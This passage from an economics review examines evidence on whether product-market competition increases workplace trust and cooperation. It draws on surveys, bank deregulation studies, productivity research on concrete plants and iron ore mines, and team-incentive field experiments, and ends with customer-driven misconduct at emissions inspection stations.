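Later theorists have not settled the matter. Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005) describe a similar conflict, in which competition increases the reward for taking customers from rivals but may shrink each firm's demand, and extend it to ordinary workers. Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, still calls the predictions of the theoretical literature ambiguous. In his model, two owners each employ a manager, who can work or shirk and then succeeds or fails. Whether an owner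 should reward a manager for beating the other one depends only on how the two managers' results are correlated. Competition affects whether the owner profits from inducing effort at all. In a market where the winner takes everything, for instance, a more productive rival leaves the owner with less to gain from inducing effort, even without any threat of liquidation.

These models are mostly about managers, whose pay an owner can tie to results. Tying pay to results is harder for people who work in teams, so the conclusions may not apply to them. But the 2011 model has its own weaknesses as a model of ordinary workers.

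One condition is that closure must hurt workers. In the model, a worker whose firm closes gets nothing for that period. If she instead finds other work quickly and recovers 2 of the 5 she would have earned, the trustworthy share in the firm of five at γ = 0.4 drops from 16% to about 4%. If she recovers 4, which is what she could have earned elsewhere anyway, she loses only 1 from closure. That is no more than the cost of effort, and closure isn't certain, so free-riding always leaves her better off. Workers who can easily find another job therefore have little reason to fear closure.

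For the threat of closure to deter free-riding, effort must also improve the firm's chance of survival enough to be worthwhile for the worker. In the model, a sound firm never closes, but real firms with excellent staff go bankrupt when a rival has a better product. Suppose that sound firms close with probability 0.3 and unsound ones with probability 0.4. To attract contributors despite this risk, firms would have to raise the wage to about 7.1. But effort now lowers the chance of closure by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.71 to a worker, less than the effort's cost of 1. Nobody contributes, even though jobs are much less secure than before.

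Insecurity of this kind could also damage cooperation that rests on favors between colleagues. Suppose the same two people repeatedly play the game in which each player has 10 euros and the pot grows by half. Each gives everything until the other keeps the money, and then never gives again. A player who keeps the money gains 2.50 euros at once but loses 5 in every later round. Giving is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three, so only extreme insecurity would end cooperation. But if the pot grows by only a tenth, the immediate gain is 4.50 euros and the later loss is 1 per round, so the chance of another round has to be at least 82%. Insecurity would therefore first end small favors whose benefit to a colleague only slightly exceeds the effort of doing them.

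An employer's promises may be fragile for similar reasons. Meccheri and Fanti (2012), in *Informal incentive labour contracts and product market competition*, model bonuses that a firm pays at its own discretion. They find that the bonuses don't vary with competition until the number of firms passes a limit, beyond which firms can't sustain them. A firm with little future profit to protect has less reason to pay a promised bonus, and workers who don't expect to receive it are less inclined to make the effort it was meant to reward.

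## Surveys and bank deregulation: do workers in competitive industries trust more?

In their 2018 article, Francois and colleagues tested the predicted link between competition and trust on American workers in different industries, on Germans who changed industry, and on American states that deregulated their banks. Each time they found more trust where there was more competition. But they measured trust with the survey question about trusting people in general, so none of the three tests observed how workers treat one another.

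### Workers in 107 American industries

The 2004 General Social Survey included unusually detailed questions for employees about their workplaces. Francois and colleagues matched about 614 of these employees to Census Bureau figures on 107 industries. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that goes to firms other than the 50 largest. This share averaged 61%, but was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for companies that make chocolate from cacao beans.

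Where the share was 10 percentage points higher, the proportion of workers who said that people can usually be trusted was 1.9 points higher. Given the margin of error, the difference could be as small as about 0.5 points or as large as 3.3. An extra year of education was associated with a 2.5-point increase in trust. The correlation between competition and trust is the oldest part of the research. *Doux commerces*, by Francois and Van Ypersele, had already reported that workers in an industry one standard deviation more competitive were about 5% more likely to give the trusting answer.

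The 1.9-point estimate comes from comparing people of similar income, education, age, sex, race, religion, marital status and occupation, in cities of similar size. When the economists also accounted for job security, the size of the workplace, supervision, relations between colleagues and the worker's own optimism, the estimate stayed between 1.6 and 2.1 points. They calculate that unmeasured differences between workers would have to matter at least 40 times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away.

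The calculation assumes that the unmeasured differences resemble the measured ones, which may not be true. Most of the competitive industries are services. The competition measure averages 84% in entertainment, hotels and restaurants and 80% in education, but 34% in manufacturing, wholesale and transport. People in services often spend their days with customers or pupils, and the controls don't measure that contact. If pleasant contact with strangers makes people more trusting, workers in these industries would give more trusting answers even if competition had no effect.

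Concentration is also an imperfect measure of competition, as the economists acknowledge. The only dentist in a remote town has no competitor, even if thousands of small practices share the national market, while two giant supermarket chains may be in a price war. Strong competition can also create concentration by driving weak firms out. The 2011 version of the research lists public administration as 77% competitive, although government offices rarely compete for customers. The later version leaves this entry out, but its estimates for the industry comparison are the same. When the economists used the share of sales outside the four largest firms instead of the 50 largest, the effects were about as large but statistically weaker.

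Trusting people might also choose competitive industries. If so, newcomers to those industries should be more trusting than newcomers elsewhere. Francois and colleagues estimated each worker's experience from age and schooling, and found no such difference among newcomers. The link between competition and trust grew with experience. Ten points more competition was associated with about 1 point more trust after 20 years of experience, and nearly 3 points more after 40 years.

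The economists take this as evidence against sorting, but it is weak evidence. The estimate for newcomers is so imprecise that its margin of error includes the 1.9 points found for all workers. Experience is calculated as age minus years of schooling minus six, so the pattern could be a difference between generations. It could also arise because trusting workers stay in competitive industries while others leave.

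In 2011 Francois and colleagues also found signs of the threshold that the closure model predicts. Trust hardly varied with competition in industries where firms outside the top 50 had less than 40% of sales. Above that level, a 10-point increase in competition was associated with a 2.8-point increase in trust. This fits the model, but the model doesn't specify where the threshold should be, and the economists chose 40% after looking at the data. Only about a quarter of the workers were in industries below 40%, too few to rule out a modest effect there.

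A better test would compare the link between competition and trust across workplaces of different sizes. In the closure model, the threat of closure has almost no effect in large groups, so the link should be strong in small workplaces and close to zero in big ones. The survey recorded workplace size in seven categories, from under 10 people to 2,000 or more. The economists controlled for size, but this only shows that small workplaces don't explain why workers in competitive industries trust more, not whether competition matters more in small workplaces.

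### Relations between colleagues

The 2004 survey can also be used to check the assumption that people with cooperative colleagues come to think better of strangers. Respondents reported whether people at work help when needed, treat each other with respect, shout, argue, or take credit for other people's ideas.

If workers in competitive industries are more trusting because their colleagues behave better, the difference in trust between industries should shrink when we compare workers whose colleagues behave equally well. Similarly, if a gym makes its members fitter only by getting them to exercise, members should be no fitter than non-members who exercise just as much.

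When all these questions were included, along with job security, workplace size and union membership, the estimated difference rose slightly, from 1.9 points to 2.1. The economists had included the questions to test a rival explanation, that competitive firms offer more pleasant workplaces to keep their staff. They conclude that relations at work do not seem to be part of how competition affects trust. But this result is also a problem for their own explanation, that competition affects trust through the behavior of colleagues.

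They could reply that the questions are crude. Most are about rudeness and intimidation, whereas the theory is about free-riding, and a team can be polite while nobody does more than the minimum. Measuring behavior badly would also hide part of the link. Still, one question was directly about helpfulness, and it is surprising that including it with more than a dozen others did not reduce the estimate. It would be useful to know whether workers in competitive industries report more helpful colleagues.

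### Germans who changed industry

A survey that follows the same people over time can rule out fixed differences in personality. The German Socio-Economic Panel asked people in 2003, 2008 and 2013 whether they agreed that "on the whole one can trust people". Francois and colleagues used 9,103 pairs of consecutive answers from 6,447 people employed outside the public sector. In a quarter of the pairs, the person had changed industries between the two answers.

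The economists measured concentration in Germany with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in an industry. The index is 1 for a monopoly, 1/3 for three equal firms and 1/4 for four. Competition is 1 minus the index. They gave each industry a single value for the whole period, because much of the apparent change between 2003 and 2008 seemed to come from changes in how firms reported their data. All the variation in competition therefore comes from people who moved between industries.

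People who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting, and those who moved to less competitive ones became less trusting. People who stayed hardly changed on average. A draft of the article gives the slope of this relationship as 0.045 in the text and 0.450 in a figure. The larger number must be right, because the economists report a clearly significant result, and the standard error of 0.189 in the figure would make a slope of 0.045 indistinguishable from zero.

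In an essay for ProSocial World, Joseph Henrich, a Harvard professor of human evolutionary biology, writes that someone who moves from an industry shared by three firms to one shared by four becomes about 4 percentage points more likely to give the trusting answer. The index falls by 1/12, and 0.45 times 1/12 is just under 4 points. With the smaller slope, the gain would be less than half a point.

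Incomes grew no faster for people who moved to competitive industries than for others, so higher pay can't explain the result. The economists also ran a placebo test to check whether people who moved between 2008 and 2013 had already been growing more trusting between 2003 and 2008. They found no sign of it. But the test could include only the 2,656 people who had answered in all three years. If a quarter of them moved, fewer than 700 were movers, and the test could have missed a moderate earlier trend.

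The test also can't detect other events that happened at the time of the move. Workers may trust people more after escaping a bullying boss, or less after losing a job. Such events would produce the German result only if they were connected with whether workers moved to a more or a less competitive industry. They might be, for instance if people who lose secure jobs tend to end up in particular industries, but I know of no obvious reason why this would favor the competitive ones.

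The German result also fits the condition that newcomers adopt the norms of the place they join, though new incentives could have changed their answers in the same way.

### States that deregulated their banks

Workers choose their industry but not when their state changes its banking laws. For much of the twentieth century, American states restricted where banks could open branches, and some confined a bank to one county or a single branch, which often gave it a local monopoly. From the 1970s, cash machines and credit scoring made it cheaper to serve distant customers, and states lifted the restrictions at different times. Intrastate reform let banks open branches anywhere in their own state, and interstate reform let in banks from other states. Credit became easier to get and more people started firms, so competition increased well beyond banking.

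Francois and colleagues combined the reform dates with 17,455 answers to the trust question from 41 states between 1973 and 1994. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

Trust = state level + year effect + state trend × time + *a* × reformed + *b* × years since reform + personal characteristics

The state level captures lasting differences between states, and the year effect captures anything that changed trust nationwide. Each state also has its own straight-line trend. "Reformed" is 0 before the reform and 1 afterwards, so *a* is an immediate jump in trust and *b* is a further gain in each later year.

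They found that trust rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points a year after interstate reform, depending on the controls, with no immediate jump. Their preferred estimate is 1.6. In their year-by-year chart, trust is flat before the reform and for about three years after it, then climbs, and seems to level off after about eight years. Henrich puts the total gain at over 12 points after a decade.

The economists tested several other explanations:

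- **Migration.** More trusting people might have moved to states that reformed. But the reforms did not noticeably change the mix of age, education, race and other characteristics that predict trust.
- **Income.** The reforms raised incomes, and richer people are more trusting. But when rising oil prices made people in oil-rich states better off, their trust did not increase.
- **Inequality.** Only intrastate reform seemed to reduce income inequality, so this can't explain an effect of interstate reform.
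- **Racial discrimination.** The effect on trust was about the same in states with more and less discrimination.

Together, these checks make the simplest alternative explanations unlikely. They don't rule out other effects of easier credit, such as households feeling more secure because they can borrow in an emergency.

The chart also shows that both openings and closures of firms increased after the reforms, which fits selection in the narrow sense better than it fits the closure model. But many young firms fail whatever their norms, and the figures don't show whether the firms that closed were less cooperative.

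### An effect that looks too large

According to the supplement to the 2018 article, trust would rise by 19 percentage points in ten years in a state that carried out both reforms at once. About 40% of the sample gave the trusting answer, so trust in a typical state would rise to nearly 60%. By comparison, the industry study implies a gap of about 16 points between workers in chocolate manufacturing and those at used-car dealers, which are near opposite ends of the scale.

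The number looks even larger if the effect comes from the workplace. Only 57% of people in the state sample had a job, so if the reforms changed only workers' answers, trust among workers must have risen by 33 points to raise the average by 19. Even the 12 points Henrich reports would require a rise of 21 points among workers. Trust could have spread from workers to their families, but that would take time too.

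Trust fell nationally over these decades, although nearly every state deregulated. The estimate is compatible with this because the year effects absorb any national decline, but if it is right, trust would have fallen far more steeply without the reforms. Francois and colleagues reply that the gain takes a full decade, is about as large as the gap in trust between college and high school graduates, and is smaller than the gap between Minnesota and New York. But those gaps have had much longer to develop, and it would be remarkable if a change in banking law could have a comparable effect within ten years.

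The result also changed between versions. In 2011 the same economists, using data from 43 states up to 1996, reported that only intrastate reform had significant effects on firm entry and trust. After that reform, trust rose by 1.0 to 1.2 points per year. The 2018 article focuses on interstate reform instead and describes the results for intrastate reform as similar. When the economists put both reforms into one equation, interstate reform no longer had a significant effect.

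The 2011 version gave a good reason for concentrating on intrastate reform, since earlier research had found it to be the main cause of new firm entry. If that is right, interstate reform should have done little for trust, because deregulation is supposed to raise trust by increasing competition. The 2018 supplement, however, finds that both reforms increased firm entry in its sample. Still, because the reform that appears to matter differs between versions, the reported significance levels probably overstate how certain the result is.

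In 2011 the economists also tested directly whether trust was higher when more firms were starting up. The relationship was close to zero, and became large only when they used the part of firm entry that could be predicted from the reform dates. By that estimate, a 10% increase in firm entry raised trust by 2.4 points. They suggest that ordinary ups and downs in firm entry are too brief to affect trust, whereas the reforms raised firm entry permanently. This is plausible if norms change slowly. But with this method, any effect of the reforms on trust counts as an effect of competition, whatever its real cause.

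### When early reformers serve as the comparison

The bank study uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in places that adopt a policy with the change in places that don't. When places adopt the policy at different dates, some comparison places have already adopted it, and their outcomes may still be changing as a result.

Suppose that trust would stay at 40% in two states if neither reformed. State A reforms first and state B later, and the three periods are equally long. The table shows the percentage who trust in two cases:

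| | Before any reform | After A's reform | After both reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect grows:** state A | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| **Effect grows:** state B | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| **Effect fades:** state A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| **Effect fades:** state B | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Suppose the effect grows over time. When A reforms, it gains 5 points on B, which is the true initial effect. When B reforms, it also gains 5 points, but A gains another 10 in the same period from its earlier reform. B therefore falls 5 points further behind, as if its reform had reduced trust. A standard regression with state and year effects averages the +5 and the −5 and finds no effect, although the reforms raised trust by 8.3 points on average.

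If the effect fades, the true average is again 8.3 points. But A's trust is falling back while B's rises, so B's reform seems to raise trust by 15 points instead of 10, and the regression gives 12.5.

In *Are two-way fixed-effect difference-in-differences estimates blowing smoke?*, Zdrojewski and Butler (2021) examined how much this matters for the bank reforms, using intrastate reform dates and data from 1972 to 1992. Over 60% of the weight in the standard regression fell on comparisons with states that had already reformed. These weights depend only on the reform dates and the years covered, so the problem arises for any outcome studied.

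Zdrojewski and Butler then tested cigarette purchases, which banking laws should not affect. In the standard regression, deregulation appeared to increase purchases by about five packs per person a year, and the effect was statistically significant. The same regression showed large effects on income growth and house prices. When they switched to a method that compares reforming states only with states that have not yet reformed, or never do, none of the three effects was distinguishable from zero. They warn that any standard regression using these reforms may produce spurious results.

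The cigarette result points to a second problem. If deregulation had no effect on smoking anywhere, states that had already reformed would be a fair comparison, because the distortion in the table can't arise without an effect that grows or fades. So unless the result was a fluke, smoking must have been changing differently in early and late reforming states for other reasons. The same could be true of trust. Francois and colleagues guard against this better than the cigarette regression does, because they give each state its own linear trend. But a linear trend doesn't help if the state's actual trend happened to change around the time of its reform.

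Their main reassurance is the chart in which trust stays flat until the reform. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022), in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*, explain why such charts can also mislead. When effects differ between states, the estimate for one year can pick up effects from other years, so a trend before the reform may look flat when it isn't. They also re-examined published results, including a well-known study of how the bank reforms affected income inequality, and found that corrected estimates often did not support the original claims.

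Neither paper re-examined trust, and the bias did not necessarily inflate that result. The reported effect on trust grows for years, and in the simple regression a growing effect makes the estimate too low. But the trust equation also includes state trends and assumes that trust keeps rising at the same rate forever, although the chart shows the rise leveling off. With those features, the bias could go in either direction.

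A corrected estimate would also be hard to get. According to the 2011 version's list of intrastate reforms, eight states and the District of Columbia had reformed before the data begin, and by the end of 1994 only Iowa had not. Alabama reformed in 1981, and ten years later the only states in the sample yet to reform were Minnesota, Arkansas and Iowa. A corrected estimate of reform's effect on trust in Alabama over that decade would depend on the answers of people in those three states, and the survey did not cover every state every year. The data may be too sparse to show whether trust rose by 12 points, by 2 or not at all.

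### Finance workers and other countries

The reforms affected competition most directly in banking itself. Limbach, Rau and Schürmann (2020), in *The Decline of Trust Across the U.S. Finance Industry*, used data from the same American survey for 1978 to 2016 and found a significant decline in trust among finance professionals, even after accounting for their demographic and economic characteristics. This doesn't fit well with the idea that competition builds trust at work, but it doesn't test that idea either, because much else happened to finance in those years, including the 2008 crisis, and trust was falling nationally.

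Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Francois and colleagues cite a study by Fischer, who used the World Values Survey and found that involvement in markets seemed to increase trust more where competition was stronger. She measured both indirectly, using the price of investment goods relative to other goods for competition and people's income for involvement in markets. In their later article, Francois and his co-authors argue that a test across countries can never be compelling, because countries differ in too many ways. In 2011 they had suggested studying sudden changes in competition instead, such as those from German reunification and the harmonisation of trade within the European Union. Their German study follows people who changed jobs, so it does not test the effect of a sudden change in competition.

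### Trust and selection among firms

Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) recounts a dispute over how to explain these findings. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry objected that nearly all theories of cooperation predict more cooperation when its benefits are greater, so the findings may have nothing to do with cultural group selection. Tim Waring, who studies cultural evolution, replied that groups can change quickly because their behavior is transmitted culturally, and that the findings support group-level selection.

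Curry's argument is stronger. Waring explains how selection could work fast enough to produce the findings, but workers who respond to incentives could change just as fast. For example, the German movers' answers changed within five years, and no firm had to fail for that to happen.

None of the three studies links workers' answers to what happened to their employers, so it remains unknown whether firms with more cooperative workers survived longer or grew faster than others. Researchers would need data on the firms themselves to find out.

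## Industry and workplace studies: what competition changes inside firms

Economists have data on the productivity of individual firms, which is how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, materials and equipment. Firms with more competitors tend to be more productive. This may be because competition drives out unproductive firms, or because it makes existing firms more productive. Productivity isn't the same as cooperation, but if competition works mainly by driving out unproductive firms, it could also spread any norm that helps a firm produce more. The case for selection in the narrow sense is weaker if competition mainly makes existing firms more productive.

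### Concrete plants

Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, compared the two explanations among American makers of ready-mix concrete. Concrete begins to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the country contains hundreds of separate markets. The product is also much the same everywhere. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so a plant can't look productive just by charging high prices.

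Backus used about 7,400 concrete plant records from 1982, 1987 and 1992, and measured competition by the number of plants per square mile. An unusually efficient plant might deter rivals, which would hide any benefit of competition. Backus therefore relied only on differences in the number of plants that local building permits and road spending predicted. Concrete is a small part of most construction budgets, so efficient concrete plants are unlikely to cause a building boom.

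Plants produced about 4% more from the same inputs where competition was one standard deviation stronger, meaning more than twice as many plants per square mile. Changes inside plants accounted for 3.39 percentage points of this gain, the closure of unproductive plants for 0.34, and customers moving to more productive plants for 0.25. The last two effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

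To separate the effects, Backus compared surviving plants that had been equally productive five years earlier. Those with more competitors tended to be more productive now. If competition worked only by closing weak plants, the two groups should have been equally productive on average. The method relies on the strong assumption that a plant's underlying efficiency changes by chance and not through its own investments.

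A second test needs fewer assumptions. Selection should raise the bottom of the productivity range and leave the top unchanged. For example, if five plants have productivity levels of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, closing the worst one raises the average from 100 to 110, but the best plant stays at 140. Backus found that the most productive plants in a market gained about as much from competition as the least productive ones, so selection can't be the whole explanation, though some could still be occurring.

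Chad Syverson had studied the same industry earlier in *Market Structure and Productivity* and attributed its pattern to selection. Where plants are close together, customers can easily switch, so inefficient producers struggle to stay profitable. But Backus points out that Syverson assumed this mechanism and did not measure how much it contributed.

About a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next, so selection had plenty of opportunity. Earlier research had found that unproductive plants are more likely to close. But the link between low productivity and closure was not noticeably stronger where there was more competition. This is a problem for the theory that competition spreads cooperative norms through firm failure. If a norm helps firms survive by making them productive, competition can hardly select for the norm without selecting for productivity.

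The result is weaker evidence against cultural group selection in the broad sense. The gains inside plants include any that came from copying successful rivals, which is one way norms are supposed to spread. A norm might also help a firm survive without raising output per worker, for instance by keeping customers loyal.

Backus has only limited evidence on what the plants did differently. Those with more competitors were more specialised in concrete and used more management hours per hour of production work. One possible reason is that owners notice slack more easily when they can compare their plant with others. If so, competition worked through better supervision, whereas the theory about trust concerns effort that nobody can supervise.

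### Iron ore mines

Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes. For nearly a century, they had supplied the region's steelmakers without foreign competition, because shipping ore there from abroad cost too much. In the early 1980s, steel production slumped in America and Europe, European ore prices fell, and Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago for much less than the local price. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and closed the others temporarily while they considered shutting them for good.

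Output per hour worked had hardly changed during the 1970s, but it doubled within a few years of the crisis. In Minnesota it was 122% higher in 1987 than in 1980. Schmitz calculated that, in each year up to 1995, mine closures accounted for at most 7% of the gain, and usually none of it. Improvements inside mines always accounted for at least 73%, and the rest came from work shifting between mines. There was little room for selection because Minnesota had only eight mines of this kind. One of the two that closed for years was small and about as productive as the average, so its closure had almost no effect on overall productivity.

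New technology and better-educated workers explain little of the gain either. According to Schmitz, most of it came from changes in work practices. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to replace a fuse or a wiper blade, or to help the repair staff when they arrived. Repair workers were divided into close to 30 job categories and could do only the jobs in their own category. A machine might stand idle while a welder waited for a pipefitter to do something the welder could easily have done. After the crisis, operators did simple repairs themselves, and some mines cut the number of repair categories to a handful.

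Some of this was cooperation in the ordinary sense. Many miners changed their habits voluntarily, and new union contracts introduced profit-sharing and joint teams of workers and managers. But at Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, employment fell by half. Management estimated that it could do without two repair workers for every five operators who learned to maintain their own machines, so operators who cooperated were also helping to eliminate their colleagues' jobs. An arbitrator also imposed one change there that the union had opposed. These gains show what workers will accept when their mine may close, but they are poor evidence that workers came to trust each other more.

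The mines seem to fit the closure model of Francois and colleagues only in part. In that model, fear for the firm makes people work harder, but there is almost no effect in large workplaces, where one person's effort can't save the firm. American iron ore mines employed 18,200 people in 1980, and Minnesota's eight mines produced nearly two-thirds of the ore, so a typical mine there probably had more than a thousand workers. Unlike the workers in the model, the miners could act together, because their union could negotiate new rules for everyone. This is closer to the argument of Powers and colleagues that people often cooperate by changing the rules they work under.

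It is less clear why the mines hadn't changed the rules earlier. Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, model the case on the basis that companies and unions had shared the industry's surplus profits before Brazilian competition began. Workers may have taken part of their share as easier work. Schmitz doubts that this explains much, because the old rules also left expensive machines idle and wasted money that the two sides could have divided. He suggests that groups within the mines may have disagreed about how to divide the savings, or doubted that others would keep their promises. If so, the old rules were a failure of cooperation that the threat of closure helped to end.

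Competition wasn't strictly necessary for such changes. At Robe River, an iron ore mine in Australia, new owners abruptly abolished similar practices in 1986, although the Australian industry was not in crisis. The union resisted, and the mine shut for a time. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. But no other Australian mine did the same for many years, which suggests managers rarely force such a conflict unless they have to.

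Firms can also respond to competition more gently. In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues worked with a chain of 193 shops that faced growing competition, and offered some of the shop teams a bonus for beating sales targets. The chain didn't measure individual performance and its staff shared out tasks flexibly, so it made sense to reward the team. Sales in those shops rose by around 3%, without any shop having to fail.

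### When work teams compete

In both industries, competition coincided with other changes, such as new contracts and layoffs. Experimenters can isolate the effect of competition by having teams compete for a prize.

In an early field experiment on competition between groups, Erev, Bornstein and Galili (1993) had people pick oranges in groups of four. When the four shared their pay equally, they picked about 30% less than when each was paid for their own oranges. When the experimenters split each group into two pairs that competed for a reward, the loss disappeared. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, review three experiments on such contests and conclude that the contests improve performance at least partly by motivating people beyond what the change in payoffs would explain.

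A larger experiment on a British fruit farm had a more complicated result. In *Team Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2012) studied seasonal workers who picked in teams of five and shared their team's pay equally. Workers could form new teams each week if all five members agreed. In August 2005 the farm began posting daily rankings of the teams' productivity. In September it added a weekly cash prize for the best team at each site and for each type of fruit.

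| Change in productivity | All teams, average | Weak teams (10th percentile) | Strong teams (90th percentile) | Teams that kept the same members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings, compared with shared pay alone | −14% | −34% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Prize, compared with rankings | +24% | No clear effect | +46% | +25% |

The 24% gain only slightly more than offset the loss caused by the rankings. With rankings and a prize together, the farm did not do significantly better than with shared pay alone.

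The losses came mainly from changes in who worked with whom. At first many people teamed up with friends, and friends were less inclined to free-ride on one another. Once the rankings appeared, good pickers left their slower friends and joined other good pickers. They benefited, but the move broke up teams in which friendship had limited free-riding. Teams that kept the same members did not get worse under the rankings and improved a lot when there was a prize, although only 14 of the 407 teams lasted through all three schemes.

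A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why this can hurt the farm. Suppose that a fast picker collects 10 kilos for each unit of effort and a slow one 6, and that people make 5 units of effort next to a friend but only 4 next to someone else. Two pairs of friends, each with one fast and one slow picker, pick 80 kilos per pair, for a total of 160. If the fast pickers leave their friends to work together, they still pick 80 kilos, but the two slow pickers, now also working without their friends, pick only 48. Each fast picker earns as much as before for less effort, while the farm's harvest falls by a fifth.

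The farm also illustrates Barclay and Krupp's objection that a successful group may simply have successful members. Competition made the teams differ more, as group selection requires, but the new differences were in ability, and a cooperative norm was not the reason the best teams won. Competing firms may also come to differ more in ability when they hire each other's best people.

The farm introduced the schemes one after another, so something else that changed during the season could have affected the results. This is less likely because productivity showed no similar jumps on those dates in earlier years.

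Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2009), in *Tournament Incentives in the Field*, ran contests between the 128 shops of a Dutch clothing and shoe chain. Shops competed in pools of five for six weeks, and the one whose sales had grown most since the previous year won. In some pools every employee of the winning shop got up to 75 euros, and in others there was no prize. Every competing shop received a weekly poster with the rankings.

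The contests raised sales growth by about 5 percentage points on average, and the effect was about the same with and without prize money, apparently because people like to win. However, the effect was large only in shops where the manager and enough of the staff were of the same sex. The researchers suggest that these managers may be better at presenting the contest to their staff or at holding the team together, but they can't rule out that the shops differed in other ways. Delfgaauw and colleagues also found no evidence of free-riding, even though some shops had many more employees than others. This gives some support to the idea that competition can motivate larger groups, which the closure model has trouble explaining.

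All of these contests were between teams with a common employer, not between firms. The fruit pickers' teams worked for one farm and the shops belonged to one chain, so a losing team stayed in business and its members kept their jobs. A common employer can also stop rivals from harming each other. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers avoided putting two shops from the same city in the same pool, partly to reduce opportunities for sabotage. Real competitors are often in the same city and have no common boss. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about fear of closure or how far people will go to damage a rival.

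### Output is not helpfulness

A team can produce more because its members help each other or because each of them works harder alone. On the fruit farm, every picker had her own row, and her output did not depend on anyone else's effort. Teammates shared the pay, so working harder benefited the whole team. The higher output therefore shows less free-riding, but not that anyone became more willing to answer a colleague's question or correct her mistake.

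Workers at the farm also answered a survey, some before the rankings began and others after the prize was introduced. Fewer people in the second group strongly agreed that they pushed their teammates to work hard or gave them instructions. This could mean that good pickers needed less pushing, or that people felt less able to push someone who wasn't a friend. More of the second group were happy with their work (21%, compared with 7% of the first), but the groups were made up of different people, so the comparison is rough.

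The most direct evidence comes from another Dutch retail chain. Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2019), in *Team Incentives, Social Cohesion, and Performance*, measured how close-knit each shop's staff were before and after a randomly chosen group of shops received a short-term team incentive. On average, the incentive had no significant effect on sales. It worked better in shops where staff were already close-knit, but it did not bring staff closer together.

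If this holds more widely, competition rewards cohesion without creating it, at least in the short run. That would count against the view that people adapt quickly when their pay depends on the team. It would fit an explanation based on selection, since competition can favor close-knit teams only if they gain more than other teams from the same opportunity. But a few weeks may be too short for relations between colleagues to change, and a bonus is a much weaker pressure than the threat of losing one's job.

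Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in America, Britain, France and Germany for *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak. But the interviews covered monitoring, targets and incentives, and a firm could score well by rewarding its best workers and getting rid of its worst, so a well-managed firm may not be a cooperative one. Backus looked at data on concrete plants from a similar survey and found no evidence of how competition had raised productivity.

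Culture is harder to measure, partly because companies describe their own so favorably. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, found no connection between the values large American companies advertise and how well those companies perform. Companies did perform better when their employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. This fits the condition that norms must affect a firm's success, although success may also make employees think better of their managers.

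A good way to test the theory would be to ask employees whether their colleagues help each other, both before and after their firm's market becomes more competitive. The 2004 American survey included such questions only once. Online employee reviews could provide repeated measurements, but reviewers are self-selected, and layoffs would probably change who writes reviews as well as what they write. A study using these reviews would have to distinguish increased anger among employees from reduced cooperation.

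### Harm to customers and the public

Competition rewards whatever attracts customers, and customers sometimes want something that harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Most drivers want their car to pass, even if it pollutes. The state limited what stations could charge, so they couldn't compete freely on price, but they could compete by being lenient.

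Car inspection stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, because the driver could go to another station the next year. This gave them a reason to be lenient. Passing a car that should fail is illegal, and its exhaust harms everyone who breathes it.

These stations could become more lenient by adaptation or by selection. A mechanic may learn to be lenient after losing a few customers. But even if no station changed its behavior, strict ones would lose business to lenient ones, and some might close. Selection among firms can favor norms that help them cheat the public as well as norms that make them better at their work.

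Cooperation inside the firm can make this worse. Suppose that five mechanics share a station's profits equally. One of them can keep a customer worth 60 euros to the station by passing a dirty car, but the risk of punishment is as bad for her as losing 20 euros. Her share of the 60 euros is only 12, so if she is selfish, she fails the car. If she cares about her colleagues' earnings as much as her own, she counts the full 60 and passes it. The mechanics face the same problem as players in a public goods game, except that here the contribution is a fraud and the public is better off when they free-ride.

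The misconduct also depends on colleagues keeping quiet. A mechanic who reports a false certificate helps strangers but harms people she sees every day, and she has more to lose by reporting it in a close-knit station. Cooperative effort is valuable because outsiders can't check it, which also makes such misconduct hard to detect.

Research on unethical pro-organizational behavior gives this argument some support. The term covers acts that break widely shared moral standards but are meant to help one's employer, such as exaggerating a product's quality or hiding bad news from customers. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, surveyed employees in two field studies. People who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favors.

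Returning favors is also one of the main reasons colleagues help each other. Employees who are treated well may therefore work harder, and some of the same people may also become willing to mislead customers for their employer. However, the employees reported their own behavior, and some may have been more honest than others. The surveys also didn't compare firms that faced more and less competition, and the study of inspection stations didn't measure how mechanics got on with each other. The idea that competition makes firms more cohesive, and that cohesion then leads to misconduct, remains a plausible guess. Many stations may not need cohesion for this, since an owner can tell a mechanic to be lenient.

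None of this requires hostility toward outsiders. A mechanic who passes a polluting car on its emissions test is doing her customer a favor and has nothing against the people who breathe the exhaust, but she gives their health less weight than her colleagues' income. Her answer to a survey question about trusting strangers might not change, so a rise in generalized trust can't rule out this kind of harm.

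## Laboratory experiments on cooperation in competing groups

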